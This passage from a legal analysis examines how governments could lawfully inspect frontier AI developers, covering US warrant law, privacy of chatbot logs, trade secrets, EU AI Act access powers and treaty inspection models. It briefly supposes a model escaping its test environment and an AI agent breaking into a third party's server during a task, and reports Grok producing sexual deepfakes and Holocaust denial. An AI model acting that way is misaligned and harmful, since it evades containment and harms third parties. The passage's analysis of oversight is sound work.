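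This is very close to the "employee-like access" that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, and a drafter could borrow much of the wording. The legal foundation is harder to copy. Nuclear operators have always needed a federal licence, and inspectors can compare what they see with detailed federal technical standards. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, so an embedded evaluator would have to use more personal judgment about what to examine, and courts distrust such discretion.

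Bank examiners have even broader access. Federal law lets examiners of national banks "make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Banks must have a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are smaller and in good condition. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site throughout the year. A bank depends on its regulators for its charter and deposit insurance, so refusing them would probably put it out of business. This may explain why banks rarely fight over entry in court, although banking is not among the four closely regulated industries that the Supreme Court listed in *Patel*.

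The comparison with banks is weaker for AI. Nearly any part of a bank's business can affect its solvency, so a bank examiner has a good reason to look at almost everything, whereas much of what happens at Google or Meta has nothing to do with frontier models. An evaluator would need access to the relevant teams and systems, which are spread across several offices and rented data centres, but not to the rest of the company. Giving an outsider an employee's access also creates a security risk, because someone who can read a model's weights may be able to copy them.

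Long postings can also make inspectors too sympathetic to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors partly for this reason. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, alleged that her managers fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But in her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, some examiners seemed reluctant to confront the bank. CAISI could rotate its evaluators among only a few companies, and some evaluators would probably hope to work for one of those companies later.

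## What may inspectors look at, copy and pass on?

Inspectors who have lawfully entered an AI developer's premises may look only at what the warrant or the company's consent covers. A company can consent only to the inspection of its own material, but its computers also hold users' conversations, which the Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 protect separately.

### Model weights

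Inspectors rarely need a copy of a model's weights. To judge whether the weights are secure, they need to see where the company stores them and who can reach them, and to read the access logs. They can test the model on the company's own machines. To check that it is the same model the company sells, they can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A hash changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the weights.

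Copying a model is risky because a thief could run the copy on rented chips and train away its safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off. Each copy also gives attackers another system to break into. In 2023, for example, hackers whom US officials linked to China got into the US Commerce Secretary's email.

On-site viewing avoids the need for a second storage site. It works best if inspectors can run the model but not download it. But the developer controls the machines and could show inspectors a different model. If the developer later deleted the weights, the agency could not repeat the test. One answer is to leave a sealed copy of the weights in the developer's vault, which the agency and the developer can open only together, and to keep the copy's hash in the agency's files.

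It is unclear whether copying a file counts as a seizure, because the owner still has the original. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not seize a stereo by writing down its serial numbers. Copying a model's weights takes much more from the owner than that, since their value depends on nobody else having them. An agency that wants a copy should ask the judge to authorize copying in the warrant.

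### Source code, training methods and internal messages

A ban on copying protects model weights better than training methods. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but an inspector could remember a one-page description of a better way to train a model and later take a job with a competitor. Secrecy alone doesn't usually entitle a company to refuse a lawful inspection, so protection for training methods has to come mainly from limits on what inspectors ask to see and from their duty to keep it confidential. For example, inspectors may need the code that runs a safety test, but not the whole codebase.

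Employees sometimes have their own right to object to a workplace search. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Supreme Court let a union official challenge the search of an office he shared with colleagues. But employers can usually consent to a search of company systems. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could let the FBI copy the hard drive of an employee's work computer, even though he kept it in a locked office, because the company owned and monitored the computer. A developer could therefore probably show inspectors staff messages on company systems, but not messages on employees' personal phones.

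### Legally privileged files

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company's employees seek legal advice from its lawyers. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), it covers junior staff as well as executives, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer writes to the company's lawyer about why a model escaped its test environment, inspectors may be unable to read the message. They can still read the logs and ask the engineer what happened.

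Someone has to separate the privileged files from the rest. After federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm, the Fourth Circuit ruled in 2019 that a judge should have done this instead of a team of government lawyers and agents. A developer could also ask for a judge to sort its files.

A company can also lose its privilege by cooperating. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to one agency can no longer withhold it from others, including people suing the company. Under a federal statute, banks keep the privilege when they give documents to their regulators. AI developers have no equivalent protection when they deal with CAISI, so their lawyers have good reason to withhold privileged files from its staff even when the company has agreed to a visit.

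### Users' conversations

Reading a chatbot's stored conversations affects the users' rights as well as the company's. A developer that opened its users' chats to officials would be like the hotel clerk in *Stoner*, trying to consent on a guest's behalf. The government's traditional answer is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

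The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed so much about his life and he had not really chosen to share them, since nobody can take part in modern society without a phone.

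The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. On 29 June 2026, it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a user's phone location data, even if the data covers only two hours and comes from a technology company. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, and officers narrowed these to nine and then to three. Google then named the three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

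*Chatrie* concerned location data, but the majority compared that data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that this reasoning applies well to chatbot conversations, because people use chatbots much like a diary. They warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone. The stronger precedent is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages.

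As of May 2026, CRS had found no federal ruling on whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. A court would now probably hold that they can. Even then, a court might accept an administrative warrant for a regulatory safety inspection, because the *Chatrie* majority was discussing searches for evidence of a crime. The Stored Communications Act is less flexible than the Fourth Amendment.

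### The Stored Communications Act

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* contains the Act's main rules for officials. Officials need a warrant to make a communications service disclose messages stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for data that a company stores or processes on customers' behalf, the text also allows a subpoena or court order if officials first notify the customer. *Warshak* held this alternative unconstitutional for the contents of emails.

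The Act requires a warrant issued under the procedures for criminal cases, so an administrative warrant to inspect a developer would not be enough to obtain the contents of protected conversations. A safety inspector could not use the Act's special court orders either, because the information must be relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation". Unless Congress changed the Act, an inspector would generally need the user's consent.

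The developer generally cannot volunteer the conversations either. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) bars companies that offer these services to the public from knowingly revealing the contents to anyone, with exceptions that include the user's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

The Act predates chatbots, so developers and officials could dispute whether it applies. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and a model's replies are both "contents", and that AI companies are covered providers. Courts have long treated the data that people send to websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. Federal agents cited the Act when they applied for a warrant directed at OpenAI. OpenAI's policy is to release user content to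 law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent.

This argument has two weak points. The Act protects stored data only if the provider may not use the contents for anything except storage and processing. A developer that trains models on its users' chats might not be covered, whereas one that promises business customers not to do so would be more clearly covered. The Act also lets a message's intended recipient consent to its disclosure, and a developer could claim to be the recipient of every prompt. If judges accepted either point, users would have to rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment.

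A company might try to solve the problem by writing inspections into its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent to a search. A clause that expressly mentions government inspectors would be more likely to count than a vague promise to cooperate with the law, but many users would never read it.

### Records held by a cloud company

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines what the government could require cloud companies to reveal about developers that rent computing power to train large models. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably protects a developer's encrypted data but not usage records, such as how much computing power it bought and when, because the cloud company keeps those records for its own business.

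Lu's argument depends on technical protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their customers. Customers can keep their own encryption keys, and they can use confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware while the chips process it, so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. She notes an objection from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from officials who work out what a text means. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, strengthens her position, although it concerned an individual's phone and not a company's training data.

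Officials inspecting a rented data hall can use a subpoena authorised by statute to obtain the customer's name, payment details, session times and types of service from the cloud company under the Stored Communications Act. These records could show that a developer had rented thousands of chips for three months without reporting a training run, but they would not show what it trained.

Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to build a way around its own encryption would probably violate the First Amendment, because writing code can be speech and the company would be undermining its public promises. This argument is less certain. The best-known dispute, over an FBI demand that Apple help unlock a gunman's iPhone in 2016, ended before a court fully resolved the question. Inspectors could often avoid the issue by requiring the developer to decrypt its own records. The developer could challenge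 the demand as too broad, but it could not plead the Fifth Amendment, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

### Passing on the company's secrets

The Trade Secrets Act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. It covers trade secrets, processes and financial data that officials learn through their jobs, including from an inspection. Offenders must lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. Prosecutions are rare, and TRAC Reports, which tracks federal cases, listed two in fiscal year 2026.

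The Act has two gaps for AI inspections. It applies to federal employees and a few others, such as private employees on assignment to an agency, so it does not obviously cover the staff of an IVO. It also forbids only disclosures that are "not authorized by law", so Congress could let an agency share a developer's secrets with other agencies or publish them.

The Freedom of Information Act lets members of the public request an agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption protects information a company actually keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer's training methods would easily qualify, but a safety failure it had already described in a blog post would not. The exemption does not allow an agency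 to withhold information from Congress.

A developer can go to court before an agency releases a document. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a judge to review the agency's decision to publish. Compensation after a leak is harder to get. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue damages after the FDA allegedly posted its trade secrets online, and *Monsanto* suggests that a company may have a claim if an agency breaks a legal guarantee of confidentiality. Compensation would not undo a leak of model weights, which is another reason for inspectors not to copy them.

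### Evidence of a crime

Agencies may not use a regulatory inspection as a substitute for a criminal search. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), brought by ten women who were arrested after a South Carolina hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine. Police and prosecutors helped design the testing policy, decided who would receive the results and coordinated arrests with a nurse. The hospital said it wanted to protect mothers and babies by getting patients into treatment. The Court held that the tests were unconstitutional without a warrant or the patients' informed consent, because their immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police.

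An AI agency could make the same mistake. If prosecutors chose which developers to inspect and what to look for, a court would probably treat the visits as criminal searches, even if the agency's ultimate goal was safer models.

*Ferguson* does not stop an inspector from reporting a crime discovered by chance. The Court distinguished the hospital's policy from cases in which doctors come across evidence during ordinary treatment. Under the plain view rule, officials may also seize an item without a further warrant if they can lawfully see and reach it and it is obviously evidence of a crime. They may not search further to find out whether it is. In *Hicks*, an officer who had entered a flat after a shooting moved a turntable to read its serial number, and the Court held that this was a separate search. An inspector who opens an unrelated folder on a hunch is acting much like the officer who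 moved the turntable.

Regulators and prosecutors can investigate the same company at the same time. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that company officials had given in a civil case brought by the FDA. The Court noted that the government had not brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

### An inspector asks for agent logs

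Suppose Congress has authorised inspections, and a developer reports that its AI agent, while doing a job for a payroll company, broke into a third party's server. An inspector arrives with an administrative warrant for records of the incident and asks for the agent's logs. The logs contain the payroll company's instructions, the agent's commands, the bank details of 3,000 workers, and sessions from 40 other customers.

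The inspector should first make sure the logs are preserved. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can require a covered provider to keep records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again, while they seek a court order or other legal authority. Meanwhile, the developer can hand over its own material, such as monitoring alerts, the agent's security settings and staff notes on the incident. The owner of the hacked server can also volunteer its logs.

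The agent's commands are the most useful evidence and the hardest to get. If Pfefferkorn is right that a model's output counts as contents, the developer is not allowed to show them to the inspector without the payroll company's consent, even though its own model wrote them. The payroll company may well agree, since it also wants to know what happened. The developer can then remove the other 40 customers' sessions and mask the bank details, which the inspector does not need. The inspector can read the rest on site and take away only the extracts needed for the report.

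If the payroll company refuses, the administrative warrant will probably not be enough to obtain the company's instructions to the agent or the agent's replies. The inspector may have to reconstruct the incident from the hacked server and the developer's records, which might show where the agent went but not why.

If the payroll company consents and the inspector finds a message in which one of its managers told the agent to break into the server, the inspector may tell the FBI. The FBI can use that message to apply for a criminal warrant for the rest of the manager's conversations. If the FBI instead asked the inspector to search those conversations under the incident warrant, the inspector would be gathering evidence for the police, and the manager could ask a court to exclude whatever the second search found.

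## How do other countries authorise inspections of AI companies?

Officials in the European Union, South Korea and China may enter AI companies' premises under laws already in force, often without a judge's approval. The EU's rules for the most capable models, however, let regulators examine a model remotely but not enter the developer's offices. British data-protection law is closest to the US approach, since the regulator needs a warrant to enter a company without its consent.

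| Law | Who may enter | Must a judge approve first? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody, but the European Commission can demand remote access | Not applicable | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for denying remote access |
| EU AI Act, a developer's own chatbot or similar product | Commission staff | Only where national law requires it | The same fine, plus daily penalties |
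| EU Digital Services Act and competition law | Commission staff | Only where national law requires it | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| French criminal law, preliminary investigation | Police | Yes, unless the occupier consents in writing | Police may force entry |
| UK data-protection law | The data regulator's staff | Yes, to enter against the company's wishes | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for ignoring a formal notice |
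| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry officials | No | Up to 30 million won for disobeying a later order |
| China's generative AI and internet security rules | Regulators and police | No | Up to suspension of the service |

### Remote access to models in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, which are products such as chatbots that run on a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. The Commission says these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

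Four articles of the Act govern the Commission's dealings with developers. *Article 91* (Commission online edition) lets it demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. The Office can demand access through an API, the channel that lets outside software use the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to add safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concerns. Article 94 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives developers procedural rights, normally including at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against them.

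The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can make a developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for their tests. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, after checking for contracts between the expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

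None of these provisions mentions entering a building. The Commission could argue that "access to the infrastructure" allows a visit to a data centre. But a developer could reply that the Act provides for access only by technical means, and that rules made under the Act cannot add a power of entry. The EU has written entry powers into several other laws, including another part of the AI Act, so their absence here looks deliberate.

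A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the Commission finds preliminary evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also keep the model off the market while it investigates.

### Entering a developer's offices to check its chatbot

The European Commission may enter premises when it is checking an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this power to the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The power has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose makers, or companies in the same group, also developed the underlying model. These would normally include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines (European Commission,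 *Article 75*).

Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the national authority. It must also tell the company the subject of the investigation, the fines it could face and its right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Officials may then enter the company's business premises, examine and copy records in any form, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

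A judge gets involved only if national law requires it. The judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask what the AI Office suspects and how serious the suspected breach is. But the judge can't decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection decision is lawful.

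A company that defies an inspection decision can be fined €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

For now, inspectors could use this power mainly to check compliance with the Act's bans and transparency rules, because most duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights, apply to models rather than to AI systems. The AI Office could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to find out why its chatbot produces fake nude pictures, but not to check how the company protects the model's weights.

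The new power also applies only within the EU, while most frontier developers are based in California and Google DeepMind is in London. Inspectors in an EU office may still be able to demand records stored elsewhere. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a law on foreign subsidies. It demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China, and Nuctech objected that handing them over could break Chinese law. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand while the case continued. The AI Office could try to demand a developer's logs from the United States in the same way, though the two laws differ and the Nuctech ruling was only interim.

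Rented data centres are another difficulty, because the AI Office may enter premises "of the operator concerned" and a cloud company could argue that its building is not the AI developer's premises.

### National inspectors and older EU powers

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as a hospital tool that one company builds on another's model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety, requires every member state to give its authorities the power to make unannounced inspections and to enter any premises that a company "uses" for its business. That wording more clearly covers a rented data hall. Each country sets the penalties for refusal and decides whether its officials can act on their own authority or must ask a court first. A developer with offices in several EU countries may therefore face different rules in each.

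The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows the Commission to inspect the largest platforms and search engines. Officials may also enter the premises of other people and companies that the Commission can ask for information, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, which reproduces the relevant article. They may ask a platform to explain its algorithms and data handling. Refusing an inspection can lead to a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover. The Act covers X, the social media platform that carries the chatbot Grok, so the Commission could use it to inspect X's offices in the EU.

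These rules follow the EU's competition law, Regulation 1/2003, which has the same maximum penalties. In cartel cases, Commission inspectors may examine and copy business records, ask staff for explanations and record their answers (European Commission, 2021). National police help the inspectors if a company resists. The regulation also lets the Commission apply for a judge's authorisation as a precaution (quoted in the legal database Lexploria).

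The Commission fines companies that interfere with inspections. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million after finding a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. A developer that deleted training logs during an AI inspection could expect to be fined too.

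### When review afterwards can replace a warrant

In Europe, the main constitutional limit on inspection powers is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Officials may interfere with these rights if the law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints.

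The European Court of Human Rights extended Article 8's protection of the home to companies' premises in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). In 1985, French officials investigating illegal agreements between road builders had raided 56 companies on the same day and seized thousands of documents. The law let the officials decide the number, length and scope of inspections. They had no warrant, and no senior police officer was present. The court found that this violated Article 8, though it accepted that governments may have more freedom to inspect business premises than homes.

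In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the court said that an effective review by a judge afterwards could have made up for the lack of a warrant. The Czech competition authority suspected bakeries of fixing prices and inspected Delta's offices without a judge's approval, which the law did not require. It fined Delta for refusing to let officials see some of its emails. The Czech courts had not examined whether the inspection was necessary, how long it lasted or how far it went, so the court again found a violation.

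In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of a server that several companies shared. The companies objected that it contained private emails and other companies' data. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because the officials kept the copy sealed until a higher authority had decided the companies' complaint. An agency that copies an AI developer's logs could also keep them sealed until any complaint is decided.

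The EU's own courts have accepted surprise inspections for longer. Ungureanu describes an early ruling in which the European Court of Justice held that competition inspections without notice did not violate Article 8, because the law provided for them and they protected the economy, but questions whether the court has protected companies enough against arbitrary use of these powers. In *Roquette Frères*, the European Court of Justice (2002) set out what national judges must check before letting police help the Commission. The Commission must explain what it suspects and why, but need not hand over its evidence.

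In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission*, the General Court in 2013 rejected the German rail company's argument that the European Commission should have had a judge's approval to inspect it and its subsidiaries. The court's ground was that EU judges could later review both the facts and the law. According to Lexploria's copy of this first ruling, the Commission had ordered the inspection in March 2011. It suspected that Deutsche Bahn was giving its own subsidiaries favourable electricity prices. According to Mondaq, the court considered the later review of paramount importance in making up for the lack of control beforehand.

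The Court of Justice agreed in 2015 that the Commission had not needed a warrant, but Deutsche Bahn still won part of its case. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning the company's freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, which the Commission used to justify two more inspections. The court annulled the decisions ordering those two inspections, because officials may follow up evidence they find by chance but may not arrive already looking for evidence outside the inspection's stated purpose. The AI Office would face the same problem if it briefed its staff on a developer's model security before a visit about its chatbot.

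When EU judges annul an inspection decision, the Commission cannot use the documents it collected. But a lawsuit does not usually stop the inspection, so officials may have read a company's secrets before the company wins. The article *Multi-level administration, inspections and fundamental rights* argues that the EU's remedies still fall short of the standards of the European Court of Human Rights.

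### The search of X's offices in Paris

On 3 February 2026 French police searched the Paris offices of X. The investigation began in January 2025 with complaints about X's algorithms, and prosecutors widened it to include Grok. Grok had generated sexual images of real people, including children, according to PetaPixel's *French X Offices Raided as Authorities Investigate Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). It had also claimed in a widely shared answer that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were built for disinfection, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France.

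The French search of X's offices rested on criminal law, not AI regulation. The prosecutor's statement, reproduced in BetaNews' *French authorities summon Elon Musk after raiding X offices* (2026), lists seven suspected offences, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. Europol, the EU's police agency, attended the search. X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater", according to *French offices of Elon Musk's X platform raided by Paris cybercrime unit* (Vandoorne and Haq, 2026).

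At the time, the case was a preliminary investigation led by a prosecutor. In such investigations, French police need either the occupier's written consent to search or a judge's authorisation, which is available for offences punishable by at least three years in prison. Some of the offences on the prosecutor's list meet that threshold. The prosecutor's office did not disclose whether it had consent or a judge's authorisation, but X's reaction makes authorisation much more likely.

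In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who can order further searches without X's consent. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that this came after Musk failed to appear for questioning in April. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, under formal investigation.

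The Paris case shows that officials can already enter the offices of a company whose chatbot may have broken the law. But the power they used, like a US criminal warrant, does not authorise routine safety checks.

### The United Kingdom

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, Britain's data-protection regulator can inspect an AI company by sending it an assessment notice, which orders the company to admit the regulator's staff to particular premises. The company can appeal to a tribunal, and except in urgent cases it need not comply until the tribunal has decided. The regulator can fine a company that ignores a notice up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

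To enter without the company's consent, the regulator must ask a judge for a warrant. The judge must find reasonable grounds to suspect that the company has broken data-protection law and that there is evidence on the premises. Normally the regulator must also have asked for access seven days earlier, and the company may argue its case before the judge. The judge can waive these steps if the matter is urgent or if warning the company would defeat the purpose of the search.

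Even an urgent warrant can take days. In March 2018 the regulator announced that it would seek a warrant, under an earlier version of the law, to search the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The regulator's officers did not get in until about four days later. Auditors hired by Facebook had entered first, with Cambridge Analytica's agreement, and left when the regulator asked them to.

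PetaPixel reports that the regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI over Grok in February 2026. The regulator could seek a warrant if it suspected that xAI had misused personal data to make sexual images, but not merely because a model might help someone build a weapon, since that is not a data-protection matter.

No British law fills that gap. The government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but repeatedly postponed a bill. The AI Security Institute began without statutory powers and depends on developers' agreement.

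### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, expressly authorises on-site inspections. If the science ministry suspects that a company has broken the Act's rules on safety, high-impact AI or labelling AI-generated content, it may demand documents and send officials into the company's offices to inspect records and facilities. The safety rules cover models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Officials don't need a judge's approval, though South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' notice.

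Refusing an inspection would cost a company very little. The Act's highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for disobeying an order to correct a violation. Refusal is not itself a finable offence, so the ministry would probably have to issue an order first. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and said it would investigate during that time only in serious cases, such as a death.

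Chinese regulators have broader powers and fewer limits. Under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, they may inspect services. Companies must cooperate, explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and provide technical help. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service.

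The measures do not explicitly give a right to enter offices, but regulations that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let police enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, including data centres, to check their security. At least two officers must attend and show identification and a notice from the police. No judge is involved, and Chinese police issue their own warrants even for criminal searches.

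### How the US rule differs

The United States and the EU differ most in when a company can put its objections to a judge. In the United States, a company can usually insist on a warrant before an inspection. In the EU, the Commission can decide to inspect, fine the company for refusing, and defend both decisions in court afterwards. Congress probably could not copy this arrangement under *Patel*.

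The US rule is less strict in at least one respect. A US inspector can get an administrative warrant by showing that the agency chose the company under a neutral plan, while a British data-protection warrant requires suspicion of a violation. An American agency with a suitable statute could therefore use warrants for routine annual inspections more easily than the British regulator could.

American inspectors would also be closer to the relevant sites. Korean officials visiting a foreign developer's Seoul office might find only a sales team, while a US agency could apply for warrants to search the headquarters where most frontier developers make their safety decisions and many of the data centres where they train their models.

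## What would a law need to specify for inspections to hold up in court?

To survive a court challenge, an inspection law should specify which companies and sites it covers, who may enter and for what purpose, how often they may inspect, and what they may examine. It should also let a developer refuse entry without penalty until a judge has approved the visit. Congress has written laws like this for chemical plants and nuclear sites, and drafters of an AI law could adapt much of the wording.

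### When a chemical plant refuses an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit ordinary factories that handle chemicals with military uses. The US Senate approved the treaty on condition that officials would get a warrant if a company turned inspectors away. Congress set out the warrant procedure in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

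Suppose the Organisation chooses a plant in Ohio that makes phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, which contains the Act, provides for these steps:

1. The Organisation tells the State Department, which sends the plant a written notice within six hours or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the plant, the time and length of the visit, and the inspectors' names and titles.
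2. US officials ask the plant's owner or manager for consent, which that person may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the plant refuses, the government applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The judge hears only the government's side, unless the government asks for a different procedure.
4. The inspectors arrive with US officials, show their credentials and keep to the terms of the warrant.

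A 1999 executive order, printed with the Act in the U.S. Code, makes the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining these warrants. So the department that would regulate AI developers under all three main bills already has a warrant procedure for private industrial sites.

For the phosgene plant, the government's sworn application must show that:

- the treaty is in force for the United States
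- the plant has to file reports under the Act and is open to routine inspection
- the purpose is to check that the plant's activities match the data it declared
- the government has listed the items, documents and areas to search
- the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year, and the visit would not take the national total for plants of this kind above 20
- the Organisation picked the plant at random, using software that weighs geographical spread and what it knows about each site
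- the visit has an earliest start and a latest finish
- the visit will not exceed the treaty's time limits unless the plant agrees

The warrant must cover the same points as the application and name the inspectors if the government knows who they are. If the application is complete, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. That leaves the judge little room to consider whether the inspection is a good idea, but the required points cover what the Supreme Court wanted a judge to check in *Camara* and *Barlow's*: legal authority, a neutral choice of target and a limit on the search.

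The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one country asks for a visit to a suspicious site in another. If a US site refused one, the government would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. No country had requested a challenge inspection by the treaty's 25th anniversary in 2022, so US courts have had no occasion to test this part of the Act.

The Act has a flaw that an AI law should avoid. A plant may withhold consent for no reason, but another section makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse an inspection "authorized by this chapter". The sensible reading is that refusing is unlawful only when inspectors have a warrant. Congress didn't say so, and in *Cardiff* the Supreme Court refused to uphold a conviction because a food law had left the same point unclear.

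### A ban on making contractors waive their rights

The 1998 Act bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the Act or the treaty, as a condition of a contract or other federal benefit. The U.S. Code's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* repeats the ban for federal contractors but lets agencies inspect whether a contractor is doing the work it promised. The Pentagon therefore could not limit its chemical purchases to companies that agreed in advance to admit the Organisation's inspectors.

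By copying this ban into an AI law, Congress would give up the argument that a developer consents to inspections by accepting a licence or a government contract. That argument is weak anyway, and the ban would make genuine consent easier to prove. A manager who knows there is no penalty for refusing and still says yes has probably agreed freely.

### The nuclear version

In 2006 Congress passed a similar law for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries have declared all their nuclear activities. Under the law, the owner of a site must receive written notice of the visit's purpose, the reason for choosing the site and the planned activities. Officials must then seek the owner's consent and, if the owner refuses, may apply for an administrative warrant.

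The 2006 law improves on the 1998 Act in ways that matter for AI. It lets the government justify choosing a site with either a neutral plan or specific evidence that a required report is wrong or incomplete, the two routes to a warrant that the Supreme Court approved in *Barlow's*. A company accused of refusing a lawful visit has 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge, and pays up to $25,000 for each day of refusal only if it loses or doesn't request one. A severability clause keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

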